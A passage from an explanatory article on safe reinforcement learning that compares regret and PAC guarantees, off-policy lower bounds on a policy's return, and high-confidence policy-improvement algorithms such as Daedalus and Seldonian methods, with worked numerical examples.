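R(T) = [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + … + [J(π*) − J(π_T)]

Learner A loses 0.60 in each of its first 300 episodes and nothing afterwards, so its regret stays at 180 however much longer it runs. Never experimenting and running the baseline for 1,000 episodes gives a regret of 200. A therefore has lower regret by that point, and the difference keeps growing.

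Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that regret doesn't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In drug treatment, rare severe complications can add up to the same regret as frequent minor side effects. Even an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst treatment. For example, a learner that uses the worst policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all others, uses the worst policy 1,000 times in the first million episodes, yet its regret after T episodes grows only as √T.

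A regret bound eventually implies a floor on return. Suppose a learner's regret over T episodes is at most 20√T and π* is worth 0.80 per episode. The learner's total return is then at least 0.80T − 20√T, which reaches the 0.54T required by the cumulative constraint only after about 5,900 episodes. Before that, the learner can satisfy the regret bound and still break the constraint, and it is most likely to do so in this early period, when it has the least data. Wu and colleagues observe that their constraint is itself a kind of regret bound, with the baseline in place of the best policy. Unlike the regret bound above, it limits the loss from the first round onwards.

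Some "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds limit the number of episodes in which the policy is more than ε worse than π*, but not how bad those episodes are or when they occur. With ε = 0.1, A has exactly 300 such episodes, so it satisfies any PAC bound that allows 300. Other PAC bounds guarantee only a near-optimal policy after N episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) motivates these guarantees with a clinical trial that can't keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. But if N is in the thousands, a guarantee about the policy after N episodes doesn't prevent the trial from doing this.

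Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill proposed a stronger version, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes for every ε at once. The learner must then converge to the best policy, but it can still run a terrible policy in some late episode. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by bounding the shortfall in every round with a function that shrinks over time, at best roughly as 1/√t. They prove that optimistic algorithms, a standard family that favours actions whose value is still uncertain, can't achieve a near-optimal version of this guarantee. The guarantee is useful late in training but offers little at the start. If the bound is 5/√t and π* is worth 0.80, it rules out policies worth less than 0.54 only from round 370.

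A limit on the distance from π* can't serve as a floor unless the user knows how good π* is. If π* has a return of 0.90, a policy within 0.1 of it has a return of at least 0.80. If π* has a return of 0.62, the same guarantee allows 0.52, which is more than the permitted 10% below the baseline. However, a learner can meet a floor by running the baseline forever, so a floor doesn't guarantee improvement.

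In *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018), the algorithm outputs two certificates for each policy before running it. One is an upper bound on how far the policy is from the best. The other is a confidence interval for the policy's expected return, which the user can compare with a floor. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certificates are correct in all episodes. An algorithm could meet that condition by always outputting the widest possible interval, so the definition also limits how often, or by how much in total, the certificates may be loose.

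A certificate gives the user information but does not stop the algorithm from running a bad policy. Someone has to intervene, for instance by running the baseline whenever the lower end of the interval is below 0.54. If the certificates are correct and the baseline is known to be worth 0.60, that rule would meet the threshold in every episode. But the intervals are wide early in training, so the rule would reject almost every alternative to the baseline. The learner would then collect data mainly from the baseline and might never learn enough about the alternatives to get one accepted.

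## How can a policy's expected return be bounded from data?

The easiest way to bound a policy's expected return is to run it many times. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's 95% lower bound is 0.05 below the sample average after about 600 independent runs, and 0.01 below it after about 15,000.

But those runs carry risk. A hospital, for example, wants a bound on a new treatment policy before any patient receives it, so it has to compute the bound from records that other policies generated. Such an off-policy lower bound can require millions of records, or more than anyone will ever collect, depending on how much the policies differ and how long the episodes are.

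### Running the policy itself

Direct runs make sense where mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test policies that a vendor delivers as a sealed program or remote service. The buyer can send the policy a state and get an action back, but can't inspect how it works. GS and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 episodes at each of several levels of sensor and motor noise, and split a failure probability of 10% across nine noise settings.

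In a task where a simulated robot has to reach a goal, one policy had an average reward of 26.45 and a Hoeffding lower bound of −273.54. The margin of 300 reflects the range of possible returns and hardly depends on how the robot behaved. That range must be about 20,000 wide to give such a margin after 10,000 runs. In another task, where a walking robot earned 2,881 on average, the same margin gave a much more useful bound of 2,581.

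GS and colleagues accept a policy if an upper confidence bound on its probability of failure is at most 5%, regardless of the bound on its reward. An episode fails if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. Each episode is recorded as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the range of the data is never wider than 0 to 1. For one walking policy, 81 failures in 10,000 episodes gave an upper bound of 1.04%.

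When the range is wide, it helps to use the observed variance as well. Maurer and Pontil published an inequality of this kind in 2009, known as an empirical Bernstein bound. For returns between 0 and b with sample variance V, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ sample mean − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 600 runs, returns between 0 and 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1, the total margin is about 0.025, roughly half of Hoeffding's. In the goal-reaching task, the last term would have been about 24 instead of 300. That is still nearly as large as the average reward, so even this inequality needs a sensible range.

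### Reweighting the returns of another policy

Suppose now that the data come from a behaviour policy π_b and the user wants to know about an evaluation policy π_e that has never run. The probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the probability that the policy takes each action, and the chance that the environment responds with each next state and reward. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. Dividing the trajectory's probability under π_e by its probability under π_b therefore cancels everything else and leaves the importance weight:

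w(τ) = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

Here τ is the trajectory, T is its length, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Multiplying the recorded return R(τ) by this weight gives the importance-weighted return. Computing it requires the probability of each recorded action under π_b, but not a model of the environment.

The average of this quantity over trajectories from π_b is exactly the expected return of π_e. Writing P_b(τ) and P_e(τ) for the trajectory's probability under each policy,

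E[w(τ)R(τ)] = Σ P_b(τ) × [P_e(τ) / P_b(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ P_e(τ)R(τ) = J(π_e).

For example, suppose an episode is a single meal. The baseline gives a low dose of insulin 80% of the time and a high dose 20% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. Low doses lead to a return of 0.5 and high doses to 0.7. The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a low-dose record and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a high-dose record. The average weighted return is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.7 = 0.66, which is the new policy's expected return. The baseline's expected return is 0.54.

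The cancellation requires that π_b could have taken every action that π_e might take. If the baseline never gives a high dose, the sum leaves out every trajectory that includes one. Thomas and colleagues show that a lower bound is still valid in this case. Returns are at least 0, so leaving out trajectories can only make the average too low. But the bound may be useless. If the baseline has no randomness and the new policy departs from it at least once in every trajectory, every weight is zero and so is the estimate.

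### How the weights multiply

In the insulin example, a return of 0.7 became a weighted return of 2.8. Over a long episode, the weight can be much larger. If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. With a range of a million, Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 600 trillion trajectories to give a bound within 0.05 of the average.

A better inequality can't fully solve this, because the data may contain little information about the new policy. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions by tossing a coin at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. On average, only one baseline trajectory in 2²⁰ matches the new policy, and all the others have a weight of zero. A dataset of 100,000 trajectories has a 91% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimated return is zero regardless of the new policy's true return.

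When the two policies are closer together, the user needs fewer trajectories, but the number still becomes large when trajectories are long. If the old policy takes each of two actions half the time and the new policy takes the first 60% of the time, the ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8. The average squared weight, which largely determines how many trajectories the user needs, then grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, to 2.2 after 20 steps and about 2,550 after 200.

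An easy improvement, called per-decision importance sampling, is to weight each reward separately. Later actions can't affect an earlier reward, so the reward at step t needs only the ratios up to step t. In the coin-toss example, the first reward then has a weight of at most 2 instead of a million, though the last reward still carries the full product. The method can give negative estimates even when returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which is a problem for some bounds, so Thomas derived a version that avoids this. In experiments on a small grid-navigation task, its mean squared error was typically 1.5 to 15 times smaller than that of weighting whole returns.

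### Cutting off the upper tail

The largest possible weighted return is often vastly larger than any that occurs in practice. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They ran a mediocre policy for 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps and used the data to evaluate a different policy. The largest possible weighted return was in the billions, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

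Their bound uses this difference by capping the weighted returns. Let Xᵢ be the weighted return of trajectory i, and choose a cut-off c. The method replaces each Xᵢ with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), so if c = 100, a value of 316 becomes 100. No Yᵢ is larger than its Xᵢ, so the expected value of Y is no larger than that of X, which is at most J(π_e). A lower bound on the expected value of Y is therefore also a lower bound on J(π_e). Because Y can't exceed c, the empirical Bernstein bound applies with c in place of the enormous range b.

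A low cut-off removes much of the real return, since rare large weights may account for most of the average, but a high one makes the range term large again. On the mountain-car data, the best cut-off was around 100, which gives a range term of about 0.009 with 95,000 trajectories.

The inequality assumes that the cut-off is fixed in advance. Trying every cut-off on the same data and keeping the one with the highest bound would favour cut-offs that happened to suit that dataset. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the trajectories to choose the cut-off. They use these to estimate the mean and variance that each cut-off would produce, predict the bound it would give on the remaining data, and choose the cut-off with the highest prediction. They then compute the actual bound once, on the remaining data.

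The method also works if the records come from several behaviour policies. It can use a different cut-off for each trajectory, dividing each capped value by its cut-off so that all the values lie between 0 and 1.

Thomas and colleagues compared four 95% lower bounds on the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories:

| Inequality | What its margin depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
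| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value and sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value and the whole observed distribution | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | Chosen cut-off and variance after capping | 0.154 |

The expected return can't be below 0, so the first two bounds are true but uninformative. Anderson's inequality puts a confidence band around the whole distribution of weighted returns. It works only if all the data come from one behaviour policy, and it tends to be loose when the distribution has no long tail.

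A second test used a simulator that Adobe built from the records of a company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 visits. The behaviour policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new policy about 0.086. The truncated bound needed 2 million trajectories to reach 0.077, just above the behaviour policy's return, and 5 million to reach 0.0803. Collecting this much data is feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but not for a hospital with a few thousand patients.

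The amount of data needed depends heavily on the details of the problem and the estimator. In his dissertation, Thomas used another company's data, episodes of 10 visits and the improved per-decision estimator. With 100,000 trajectories, the lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, compared with 0.432% for the policy then in use.

### Approximate bounds

All the inequalities so far are exact, meaning that their error rate never exceeds δ as long as their assumptions hold. They have to hold for even the worst distribution consistent with those assumptions, so they are looser than most real distributions require. A user who accepts an error rate of roughly δ can get a much tighter bound.

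**Student's t-test** treats the sample mean as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples if no single value dominates. The bound is the sample mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation divided by √n. With 600 direct runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.007 below the sample mean, compared with 0.025 for the empirical Bernstein bound and 0.05 for Hoeffding's.

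The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the sample mean from the data. A program draws n values from the dataset with replacement, records their average and repeats this about 2,000 times. The spread of those averages shows how much the original average might vary. A common version, called bias-corrected and accelerated, also adjusts for skew.

Thomas and colleagues measured how often each lower bound exceeded the true mean, using samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. Each bound had a nominal error rate of 5%. The truncated bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as they grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% at all sample sizes, but it was somewhat above 5% in a longer run for the dissertation, which included samples as small as five.

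The t-test is conservative here because the distribution has a long upper tail, as importance-weighted returns do. A sample usually overestimates the mean only if it contains some unusually large values, which also raise the standard deviation and so widen the margin. But with a long lower tail, the t-test can err far more often than 5% of the time.

The earlier policy earns 0.70 except when it kills the patient, which happens once in 1,000 episodes. A death is scored at −99.3, so the policy's expected return is 0.60. There is a 55% chance that 599 direct runs contain no death, and both the t-test and the bootstrap then give a lower bound of 0.70, which is above the expected return. They would therefore be wrong more than half the time, despite a nominal error rate of 5%. Hoeffding's bound with the correct range would be valid, but too far below zero to be useful.

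Thomas defends approximate bounds by arguing that medical researchers already rely on the bootstrap, and that assuming the environment doesn't change may be less accurate than assuming the sample mean is normally distributed. This defense is reasonable for advertising, where there are many records and single visits matter little, but it is weak when the main worry is a rare disaster.

### Weighted and doubly robust estimators

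Starting from an estimate that varies less can also tighten the bound. Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights, whereas ordinary importance sampling divides it by the number of trajectories. This makes the estimate a weighted average of the recorded returns, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. In Thomas's experiments, its mean squared error was often several orders of magnitude smaller than that of ordinary importance sampling.

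This estimate is biased. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the recorded return, which is an estimate of the old policy's performance. The estimate moves towards the new policy's performance only as data accumulate. Thomas found that when the new policy was worse than the old one and there were few trajectories, bootstrap lower bounds built on this method exceeded the new policy's true performance much more than 5% of the time.

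He considers this tolerable because the bounds were usually below the old policy's expected return, so they would seldom lead anyone to think the new policy was better. But this defence depends on the threshold. Suppose the baseline's expected return is 0.60 and the user allows a 10% shortfall, so the threshold is 0.54. If the new policy's expected return is 0.40 but the estimate is close to 0.60, the bound may well exceed 0.54.

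An alternative is to avoid weights altogether by learning a model of the environment from the records and simulating the new policy in it. This usually varies much less, but the estimate is wrong if the model is. Doubly robust estimators combine the two. They start from a model's prediction and use importance weights only to correct its errors. For an episode with one decision, the estimate from a record with state s, action a and reward r is

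predicted reward of π_e in s + w × (r − predicted reward of a in s).

In the insulin example, suppose the model correctly predicts a return of 0.5 for low doses but predicts 0.68 for high doses, when the true return is 0.7. Its prediction for the new policy is 0.644. Each high-dose record adds a correction of 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, and a fifth of the records are high-dose, so the average correction is 0.016. The total is 0.66, the new policy's true expected return. The weights are the same as before but multiply an error of 0.02 instead of a return of 0.7, so the estimate varies much less. The estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the model's predictions are correct.

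*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) compared the three approaches on mountain car. A partly trained agent generated the data, taking random actions 30% of the time. Each of ten rounds used 20 fresh trajectories from a batch of 300 to train a new policy, and the rest of the batch to compute a bootstrap lower bound on that policy's return. The learning algorithm was not given the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so it had to estimate them.

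Two of the three training methods produced policies better than the data. The bounds based on weighted importance sampling never showed this improvement, but the bounds from the model and from the doubly robust estimator did, by the fourth round for one of the training methods. Mountain car is easy to model, however, and the bootstrap measures only how much an estimate would vary with a different sample, so it won't reveal that a model can't represent the environment.

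Doubly robust estimators also have high variance when the policies differ a lot, because they still multiply by the ratio between the policies' action probabilities (*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, 2025). Limiting this ratio reduces the variance but introduces bias.

### Can any method avoid the exponential growth?

Researchers call the exponential growth of error with episode length the curse of horizon. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example where this growth seems absurd. Suppose the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random and the user wants to evaluate a deterministic policy. In a simple environment, a moderately large dataset records the result of every action in every state many times. This is enough information to evaluate the new policy, yet importance sampling discards most of it because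 almost no trajectory matches that policy throughout.

Marginalised importance sampling uses this information by comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. If d_e(s, a) and d_b(s, a) are these frequencies, each recorded reward gets the weight d_e(s, a) / d_b(s, a), with no product over steps. In the coin-toss example, if the two policies visit the states equally often, this weight is 2 or 0 at every step, whether the episode lasts 20 steps or 2,000.

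The user no longer knows the weights, though. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) notes that the weights depend on how often each policy reaches each state, which is usually unknown even when the action probabilities are known. An algorithm has to estimate the weights, and an error in the estimate biases the result.

The recorded state must also contain everything from the past that affects the future. Suppose the records list blood sugar but omit insulin still active from an earlier dose. Two patients with the same recorded state may be in different conditions, and averaging over them can give the wrong answer. Ordinary importance sampling doesn't have this problem, provided both policies choose their actions from the recorded information. Adding more of the history to the state can help, but it makes the weights vary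 more, and with the whole history included they become the original product.

The two policies also have to visit similar states. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) requires a positive chance of observing every state and action that the evaluated policy can reach, and warns that the estimate is imprecise if the policy often visits states that are rare in the data. Evaluating one policy still requires less coverage than finding the best policy because, as Steier observes, it requires data only along the paths that the evaluated policy takes.

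| Method | Can error grow exponentially with horizon? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting whole returns or single rewards | Yes | Known action probabilities |
| Weighted importance sampling | Yes | Known action probabilities; enough data for the bias to fade |
| Doubly robust, with products of ratios | Yes, unless the model is very accurate | Correct weights or a correct model |
| Marginalised ratios | No | Complete states, overlapping visits, well-estimated ratios |
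| Learned model | No | Complete states, overlapping visits, a model that fits the environment |

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) states that with large state spaces, exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable without such assumptions about the problem. For example, a lock might open only after the correct sequence of 20 left and right turns, with each sequence leading to a different state. Random turns produce the correct sequence about once in a million attempts. If the data don't contain it, no calculation can determine whether a policy that follows it will open the lock.

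When states are complete and recur, records from different trajectories can be combined, and the amount of data needed may grow only polynomially with episode length. Exact bounds based on products of weights need few assumptions but are too loose to be useful for long episodes. Methods that combine records can give a useful number for long episodes, but it is a valid lower bound only if the states, ratios or model are good enough, and it may not be possible to check this with the same data.

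### Bounds that remain valid at any stopping time

An ordinary confidence bound is guaranteed to hold at its stated confidence level only if the number of trajectories is chosen in advance. People tend to check the bound as data arrive and stop when it looks good, but each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. If returns vary at all, someone who keeps collecting trajectories and recomputing Hoeffding's lower bound forever is certain to see it exceed the true expected return at some point.

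A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The user can therefore check the bounds as often as they like and stop collecting data at any time. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's construction, which is based on betting.

To test whether the true mean could be as low as m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that observations will be above m. After an observation X, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

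1 + λ(X − m),

where λ is the stake, chosen before seeing X. If the true mean is m or less, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the gambler can't expect to profit. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a gambler who turns 1 unit into 20 has strong evidence that the mean is above m. The lower bound is the smallest m against which no gambler has yet reached 20.

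Suppose every run of a policy returns 0.70 and the threshold is 0.60. With a stake of 1, each run multiplies the wealth by 1.1, so the wealth passes 20 after 32 runs, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 150. Betting takes fewer runs here because the returns don't vary. If the returns are instead 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, even the best fixed stake takes about 140 runs on average. The gambler doesn't know the best stake in advance, so practical methods adjust it using the mean and variance of the data so far.

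This adaptation is particularly useful for weighted data. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies these bounds to experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that the largest possible weight no longer multiplies the margin directly. The bound can be much tighter than Hoeffding's when the weighted values vary little.

Betting can also give a lower bound without a cut-off. The weighted return X is never below 0, so a stake of λ on X exceeding m loses at most λm, and the gambler cannot go into debt as long as λ is at most 1/m. The method does not require knowing how large X could be. But if almost all the weights are zero, the gambler loses a little on nearly every trajectory and may see millions of them before a win. Betting therefore improves the bound for a given set of weighted returns but does not remove the curse of horizon.

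Many applications have only one decision per episode, so the ratios never multiply. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences built from doubly robust estimates in this setting. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies betting to transition probabilities instead, which suits methods that learn a model.

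*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends betting-based bounds to tasks with many steps. An algorithm trains a new policy in a simulator, and a bound computed from the baseline's real trajectories determines whether the policy can be used. The bound weights each step's cost by the product of the ratios up to that step. Because it uses only real data, the bound remains valid even if the simulator is inaccurate.

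They bound expected cost from above. Capping the weights makes the estimate too low, which is harmless for a lower bound on return but makes a harmful policy look safer than it is when the estimate is of cost. A betting upper bound also needs a maximum possible value, so the cap can't be dropped. Their guarantee therefore assumes that the product of ratios never exceeds the chosen cap.

The average weight at each step provides a check on this assumption. Without a cap it is exactly 1, so an average below 1 suggests that the cap has reduced some weights. In the coin-toss example with a cap of 10, the average is still 1 after three steps, when the largest product is 8. It is 0.625 after four steps and about 0.00001 after 20, so the estimate would miss almost all of the cost at the end of the episode. Tangri and Calliess suggest penalising the new policy during training for departing from the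 baseline, which keeps the ratios close to 1 and reduces the number of real trajectories needed.

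## How does an algorithm return only policies that pass a safety test?

A lower bound helps a user decide whether to accept a proposed policy. An algorithm also has to find a policy worth testing, usually from the same limited data. If it uses the same data to search and to test, it will tend to pick a policy whose return is overestimated on those data, and the bound will then be wrong with probability greater than δ.

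Thomas and colleagues dealt with this in 2015 by splitting the data. Their algorithm, High Confidence Policy Improvement, works as follows:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches J₀. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the user keeps the baseline.

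If the candidate's expected return is below J₀, it passes the test with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds however the algorithm chooses the candidate, as long as it doesn't use the test set to choose. The algorithm could even pick a candidate at random, although a random candidate would rarely pass.

### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would choose the policy with the highest estimated return. That policy may differ so much from the baseline that its importance weights vary widely, which makes its lower bound low even if the policy is good. The search therefore also predicts the bound each policy would get in the test, using the mean and variance from the search set and the number of trajectories in the test set.

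Suppose there are 5,000 trajectories, so the search uses 1,000 and the test uses 4,000, and the threshold is 0.60. One policy has an estimated return of 0.75 and a predicted bound of 0.57. Another has an estimated return of 0.68 and a predicted bound of 0.61. The search picks the second policy because it compares estimated returns only among policies predicted to pass the test. If no policy is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

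Splitting the data makes the test only slightly less precise. For bounds whose margin shrinks as 1/√n, testing on four fifths of the data instead of all of it widens the margin by about 12%. The split has a greater drawback, because it leaves only a fifth of the data to search for a good policy.

### Why the candidate gets only one test

Thomas also considered a simpler approach, which uses all the data to find the policy with the highest lower bound and returns that policy if its bound reaches the threshold. In preliminary experiments, the approach's error rates were much too high. Thomas compares this to forming a hypothesis from a dataset and then testing it on the same dataset.

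Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If 100 policies all fall just short of the threshold, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by mistake, at least one would pass on 99.4% of datasets. When policies are tested on the same data, their errors aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Splitting δ among the candidates is impractical because a search over a policy's numerical parameters may compare many thousands of candidates.

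A policy search needs to find only one good policy, so it can compare any number of policies on the search set and use all of δ for a single test. Medical researchers, by contrast, often have to test several hypotheses because they want to know which symptoms a drug relieves.

### Overfitting in the search

Splitting the trajectories into a search set and a test set keeps the search from biasing the test, but the search can still overfit. With few trajectories, it tends to find a policy that scores very well on the search set but fails the test. The user is then safe but gets no improvement.

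To reduce this overfitting, Thomas and colleagues limit how far the candidate may depart from the baseline π₀. They search only among mixtures of the form

κπ(a|s) + (1 − κ)π₀(a|s),

where κ is between 0 and 1. If κ = 0.5 and the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever π is. A small κ leaves less room for overfitting but also rules out larger improvements.

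The algorithm chooses κ by cross-validation. With 50 trajectories in total, the search set has ten, which the algorithm splits into five pairs. For each value of κ, it optimises a policy on four of the pairs and scores that policy on the fifth, repeating this until it has used each pair once for scoring. It then uses the κ with the best average score to optimise a policy on all ten trajectories.

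### How much data it took

With δ = 0.05, Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm on a 16-square gridworld where an agent walks to a goal, on mountain car, and on an online advertising simulator built from a large company's records.

On mountain car, the exact bound never led to a change of policy with 50 trajectories. It led to an improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap, which is only approximate, needed the least data, and Thomas's dissertation reports improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. With 5,000 trajectories, the exact bound, the t-test and the bootstrap all led to an optimal policy.

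These numbers are much smaller than the millions of trajectories that the advertising evaluation in the previous section required, partly because the search can choose a policy that is easy to evaluate, whereas an evaluator has to accept whatever policy it is given. The initial policies also left a lot of room for improvement. In the dissertation's version of the gridworld, the initial policy had a return of only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital whose current treatment is already close to the best possible would need a much narrower margin of error to show any gain.

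On the gridworld with 700 trajectories, cross-validation slightly reduced the return of policies chosen with the bootstrap, apparently because it kept them too close to the baseline when overfitting was no longer a problem.

### Releasing one policy after another

High Confidence Policy Improvement changes the policy once. Thomas and colleagues extended it to change the policy repeatedly, and called the resulting algorithm Daedalus.

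Daedalus keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the baseline. It runs the approved policy with the highest estimated return for a fixed number of episodes, say 50, and adds a fifth of the new trajectories to the search set and the rest to the test set. It then proposes one candidate and tests it. If the candidate passes and also looks better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list. Then the cycle repeats.

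Daedalus runs only policies that have passed the test, so the guarantee on the final policy extends to the training period, and the algorithm doesn't need a budget of past surplus. If no test errs, the expected return is at least J₀ in every episode. But Daedalus explores only through the randomness of the approved policies. If the baseline is deterministic, Daedalus may never approve a change.

The threshold J₀ usually stays at the baseline's level. Suppose the baseline earns 0.60 and Daedalus finds a policy worth 0.75. If it later switches to one worth 0.62, the switch is a clear loss but doesn't count as an error. The user can prevent this by raising J₀ after each improvement, but that makes the test harder for later candidates to pass.

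Releasing policies repeatedly also lets errors accumulate. Each test wrongly approves a bad policy with probability at most δ, and the probability of at least one error in k tests is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

Pr(at least one bad approval) ≤ δ + δ + … + δ = kδ.

The 2015 paper gives this bound as min{1, 2δ} for any k, which is correct only for up to two tests. The dissertation, from later the same year, gives the correct formula, min{1, kδ}. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything. Because k includes the tests that candidates failed, a system that tests a new candidate every week loses its guarantee within five months, even if it never changes the policy.

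The standard fix is to use a smaller failure probability for each successive test, such as δ/(k(k + 1)) for the kth test. These probabilities are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds δ, however many tests there are. The table shows the effect for δ = 0.05. The third column assumes that every candidate is just below the threshold and that the errors are independent. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality to compare the number of episodes needed for a given margin with the number needed for a single test at 0.05.

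| Tests, k | Bound kδ | Chance of an error if each test errs 5% of the time | Share for the kth test | Episodes needed for the kth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.025 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 10% | 9.8% | 0.0083 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 0.00045 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 0.00012 | 3.0 times |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 0.000005 | 4.1 times |

The hundredth test needs only about four times as much data as a single test, so a permanent guarantee is practical with an exact bound. It is harder to get with the bootstrap, because the permitted error is below 1 in 2,000 by the tenth test, and a set of 2,000 resamples has almost none that far out in the tail.

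### What goes wrong when tests share data

Daedalus empties the test set whenever it approves a policy. This is a drawback because the next candidate starts with no test data. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps all the test data.

The proof no longer holds because Daedalus2 keeps the data. The first batch of test data determines whether the first candidate passes, and so which policy runs next. That policy generates new search data, which Daedalus2 uses to choose the second candidate. Daedalus2 then tests the second candidate partly on the first batch, even though that batch influenced the choice. The importance-weighted returns from this batch may then no longer be correct on average.

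The problem doesn't arise before the first approval. Until a candidate passes, the baseline keeps running regardless of what the test data contain, and the algorithm uses only search data to choose new candidates. Daedalus can therefore keep using the same test set after a failed test. Daedalus2 with an exact bound also keeps its guarantee until the policy first changes.

Thomas and colleagues argue that the bias is small because each test reveals only whether a policy passed, and that the benefit of a larger test set far outweighs it. In their experiments, Daedalus2 never wrongly approved a policy on the gridworld or in advertising, and on mountain car its rate of wrong approvals stayed below 0.6%, well under the permitted 5%. It also learned more from the same amount of data than a single round of search and testing. With 200 mountain-car trajectories and an approximate bound, Daedalus2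 reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with about 0.60 for the single round, because each better policy generated more useful data for finding the next one.

The low error rates are reassuring, but the experiments don't test the procedure very hard. When the initial policy is poor, most candidates from a sensible search are better than it, so the test has few bad candidates to approve by mistake. A more demanding experiment would set the threshold just above what any policy can achieve, so that every approval is an error.

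### Letting the user state several constraints

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues generalised the same design beyond return. They call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies every constraint of the form

Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ,

where gᵢ measures some undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The name, as UMass Amherst explains, comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A floor on return is the special case g(π) = J₀ − J(π).

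The user can state several constraints, each with its own failure probability. The algorithm searches for a candidate policy that is predicted to satisfy all of them, then tests it against each constraint on the data it set aside. The guarantees apply separately, so the probability of violating at least one constraint can be as high as the sum of the failure probabilities. Adding constraints also makes the algorithm more likely to return "no solution found".

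In reinforcement learning, the user only has to score the harm in each recorded episode. The algorithm then estimates the average score under a new policy and requires it to be no higher than the average under the current policy.

In the simulated diabetes experiment described earlier, the ordinary algorithm, which had no separate constraint on low blood sugar, returned some policies that had both a lower return and more low blood sugar than the initial policy. The Seldonian algorithm did not fail in any of 200 trials, which puts its failure rate at or below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

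The design also works for predictions. Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence.

Thomas and colleagues are clear that the framework doesn't help with harms that the user never thought of.

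### Testing a language model

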